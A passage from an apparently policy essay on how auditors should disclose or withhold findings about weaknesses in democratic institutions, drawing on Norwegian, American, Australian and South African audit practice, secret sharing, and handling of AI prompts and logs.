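The two members in the minority relied on the auditor general's judgement that the summary broke no security rules. They said the public had a legitimate interest in knowing about weaknesses in national security, and pointed out that a commission's frank report on the terrorist attacks of 22 July 2011 had been made public in full. They did not want to release the original, more detailed report.

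The majority's argument is strong for findings about guards and troops, where outsiders cannot know all the relevant facts, but weak for findings about public law, because a good lawyer could discover most of what ministers know about a published statute.

The presidium divided along party lines. The four members who opposed declassification belonged to the governing parties or an ally, and the other two belonged to Labour, then in opposition. So if a parliamentary majority makes the final decision, the government's supporters will often control it. A better rule would let a minority of the committee, perhaps a third, send a disputed classification to an independent reviewer. The minority should not be able to publish on its own, since an extremist party may hold a third of the seats, as the AfD does in Thuringia.

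A parliament can also give the coordinator some democratic authority by electing its head with a two-thirds majority and setting its powers in a statute. The same majority could extend an embargo by a public vote. The coordinator would still make mistakes, and it cannot undo publication, so it should be slower to release a finding about the army than one about parliamentary procedure.

### A public summary and a confidential annex

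Auditors in several countries already publish the general result and give the sensitive details to a smaller group. For its report on weapons, for example, GAO left out the names of the programmes it examined, illustrated some points with fictitious weapons, and planned a classified briefing for Congress.

The Defense Department, the institution being audited, reviewed the report for security before its release and could have removed criticism by calling it sensitive. The published text was still harsh and cited poor password management among other basic faults, so the department evidently did not remove everything embarrassing, but readers cannot tell what it might have removed.

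In Norway the audited ministries had more influence. After the auditor general criticised the police and the armed forces, the ministries responsible for them opposed releasing the summary. In February 2017 the defence ministry offered a new version that it was willing to publish. The auditor general's office refused it because further rewriting would have made the problem look less serious. The committee held an open hearing in March and complained that it could not examine the case properly while the documents were secret.

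Jonas Gahr Støre, then the opposition leader, said the secrecy gave the impression that the government was "trying to cover up its own problems", according to The Local. That May, members of parliament had to switch off all their devices before discussing the details in a soundproof room. Parliament also ordered a follow-up audit (Stortinget, 2018). The auditor general's office published the results in unclassified form (Riksrevisjonen, 2018), and the committee held an open hearing on them in August 2018. The authorities could therefore discuss the subject openly, almost two years after the first report.

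Sometimes a public version is impossible. In 2020 Norway's defence minister said that the ministry and the auditor general had tried and failed to write an unclassified version of an audit of the air force's fighter aircraft (Stortinget, 2020).

Australian law sends confidential audit findings to the wrong people. Parliament of Australia's *The future of the MPR* explains that the auditor-general can write a confidential report for ministers but not for parliament. In a yearly review of major military projects, the defence department withheld some details of four projects one year and of twelve the next. The audit office questioned whether it was worth checking information that parliament would never see.

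The parliamentary committee accepted that an enemy might learn about weaknesses from published details. It recommended that the audit office give the committee a confidential submission alongside the public report, and that the department brief members privately. It also warned that private briefings must not be used to tell the public and the rest of parliament less.

South Africa's *Public Audit Act, 2004* places two useful limits on secrecy. On a minister's written advice, the auditor-general may leave classified details out of a report on certain secret accounts, but the report must state that he has done so. He can also still disclose irregular or wasteful spending.

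An institutional audit could adopt a similar rule. The auditors could leave out how someone might exploit a weakness, but would always publish how many findings they had withheld. They would also publish which office was responsible for repairing each weakness and when it received the finding, except in the few cases where naming the office would reveal too much. Officials would then find it harder to use secrecy to avoid criticism, because everyone could see how long they had done nothing. Forethought would also have independent auditors check that redactions are appropriate, and here too someone other than the audited institution should do this.

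### Splitting a finding into parts

Auditors can also divide a finding so that no single recipient holds all of it. If a weakness arises from two regulations, one official could review the first and another the second.

Splitting a finding between two officials makes a leak less harmful, but it can also keep the weakness from being fixed. When the danger comes from the two halves combined, neither official can see it, and each may reasonably decide that his half is unimportant. A plotter with one half may also be able to use an AI model to work out the other, as the trial with incomplete tax schemes suggested.

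Splitting a finding among several people works better for storing it than for acting on it. Adi Shamir published a cryptographic method for this, called secret sharing, in 1979. Suppose the secret is the number 7. The auditors choose a random straight line that meets the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and give each holder one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two holders can draw the line and find the 7, but one holder cannot, because a line through a single point could meet the axis at any value.

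In practice the secret is the key to an encrypted file, and the arithmetic is chosen so that one point reveals nothing about the key. Using a curve instead of a line requires three holders to combine their shares. If five people each have a 2% chance of leaking their share and any three shares open the file, the chance that enough of them leak is about one in 13,000. If each person had the whole file, the chance of a leak would be about 10%.

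That figure again depends on the holders being independent, and three from the same party could agree to open the file. The protection also ends once someone opens the file legitimately, because the people repairing a weakness have to read about it. Secret sharing is therefore most useful for findings that nobody is working on yet, and for a reserve copy that a coordinator, a court and an opposition member could open together if the government destroyed its own copy.

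### Prompts, logs and drafts

An audit leaves many copies of a finding besides the final report. If the auditors use an AI model, their instructions to it show what they suspected, and its answers may contain the finding in full. Copies also remain in notes, emails, backups and the drafts that auditors send to the institution for correction. If ten such copies each have a 1% chance of reaching an outsider, the chance that at least one does is about 10%, roughly the same as if five recipients each had a 2% chance of leaking the finding.

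The rejected leads need protection too. A model that searches a body of law flags many possible weaknesses that the auditors dismiss, sometimes wrongly. A plotter with the full list could look for real weaknesses among the rejected leads.

Interviews spread findings before anyone writes them down. Zillessen (2025) says in *Die vorbereitete Demokratie* that people interviewed for the Thuringia project quickly began to notice weak points in their own institutions. The project team wanted this effect because it helped the interviewees prepare. In an army, an ambitious officer could learn from the same questions where to look for weak points.

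The Office of the Auditor General of Canada registers the officials and outsiders who receive its controlled documents and reminds officials that they must keep the documents confidential, according to its *Management of Controlled Documents*. In *What to Expect*, a guide for the institutions it audits, the office says it makes every effort to keep audit information in its direct possession.

When auditors use an AI company's model over the internet, the company receives every prompt and may store it. A promise to delete the records may not be enough. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that its users had deleted, as possible evidence in a lawsuit by The New York Times. The order did not apply to customers with an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing, so auditors should ask for such an agreement. For restricted documents, they should run an open-weight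 model on their own machines, with no connection to the internet, even if it is weaker than the best commercial models.

Deleting every record of an audit would help a dishonest auditor. Forethought recommends that AI developers log how people use their models and review the logs alongside each user's role and duties, since a harmful pattern may appear only over many sessions. An official who searches his own country's laws for weaknesses needs the same supervision.

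The audit should leave one complete log, with all other copies deleted, and the body that runs the audit should not control it. If a ministry runs the audit, the national audit office or an opposition-led committee could hold the log in encrypted form, with the key divided by secret sharing. Reviewers would open the log only to investigate a suspected abuse or to check a random sample of sessions. Because they would see some findings, the auditors should count them as recipients when estimating the risk of a leak.

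### Three decisions

The table applies these considerations to three invented findings. The periods are suggestions, and an approaching election could shorten any of them.

| Finding | Who hears first | What the public learns | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parliament's rules do not say what happens if the presiding member refuses to hold a vote | The leaders of all party groups, with a draft amendment | Everything | Two weeks |
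| A flaw in a voting machine could alter votes | The manufacturer, the body that certifies the machine and an independent coordinator | A summary with precautions, then most of the report after the repair | 90 days for a patch, with a separate date for installing it |
| One commander can move armed units without a second approval | The defence minister, and the chair and a senior opposition member of the defence committee | That the committee has reviewed the approval rules | 60 days |

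The parliamentary gap is the easiest case to decide. The rules are public, so plotters can find the gap themselves, and a simple majority can close it in an afternoon. Both facts favour early publication under the test for publishing or withholding. A long embargo would probably fail anyway, because the party leaders will consult their members and more than forty people will soon have read the finding.

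Telling every leader means telling the party most likely to abuse the chair. That party gets two weeks' notice of a gap it cannot use until one of its members presides. If parliament has already dissolved for an election, nobody can change the rules until the new members meet, so the auditors should tell the party leaders and parliament's lawyers but delay publication to give the lawyers time to prepare a court application. If the majority is blocking the amendment because it expects to hold the chair, the auditors have little reason to delay publication.

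The technical report on the voting machine should go to the manufacturer on the first day, which did not happen in Georgia. The certifying body and the coordinator should receive it at the same time, so that the manufacturer cannot suppress it. Local election offices need to know which precautions to take, but not how an attack would work. If fifty offices each had an independent 2% chance of leaking the technical details, the chance of at least one leak would be 64%.

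The public summary should state what the tests could not show, including whether anyone had ever used the flaw. If the patch won't be ready by polling day, the auditors should release the precautions and press for a hand check of paper ballots. Unless they have evidence of an actual attack, they should avoid publishing a new finding between polling day and when the result is certified, because a losing candidate could present it as proof of fraud. Some people will call the delay a cover-up, and the coordinator can answer them better if it announced this rule before the campaign began.

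The dependence on one commander calls for the most secrecy. The regulations are restricted, so an outsider is unlikely to discover the weakness, and the ministry can add a second approval without announcing it. Three people who have access to a finding for 60 days are also much less likely to leak it than a full committee that has access for several years. The finding should describe the post and leave out the officer who holds it. He already knows his own powers, and the ministry can tell him about the new rule when it takes effect.

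The opposition member is on the list because the minister might prefer to keep the arrangement. If the ministry has not changed the regulation after 60 days, the whole defence committee should discuss it in a closed session. If that fails, parliament can pass a law requiring two approvals for any order that sends armed units into a city. The government's opponents can argue publicly for this law without mentioning the regulation, since many people would support it on principle.

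None of these steps removes a head of government who already controls the minister, the committee's majority and the commander. In that case the auditors gain little by keeping the weakness secret from the public, because the person most able to use it knows about it and will not repair it. They should tell the public that one person alone can order troops into the streets, but still withhold the details that would help a rival officer.
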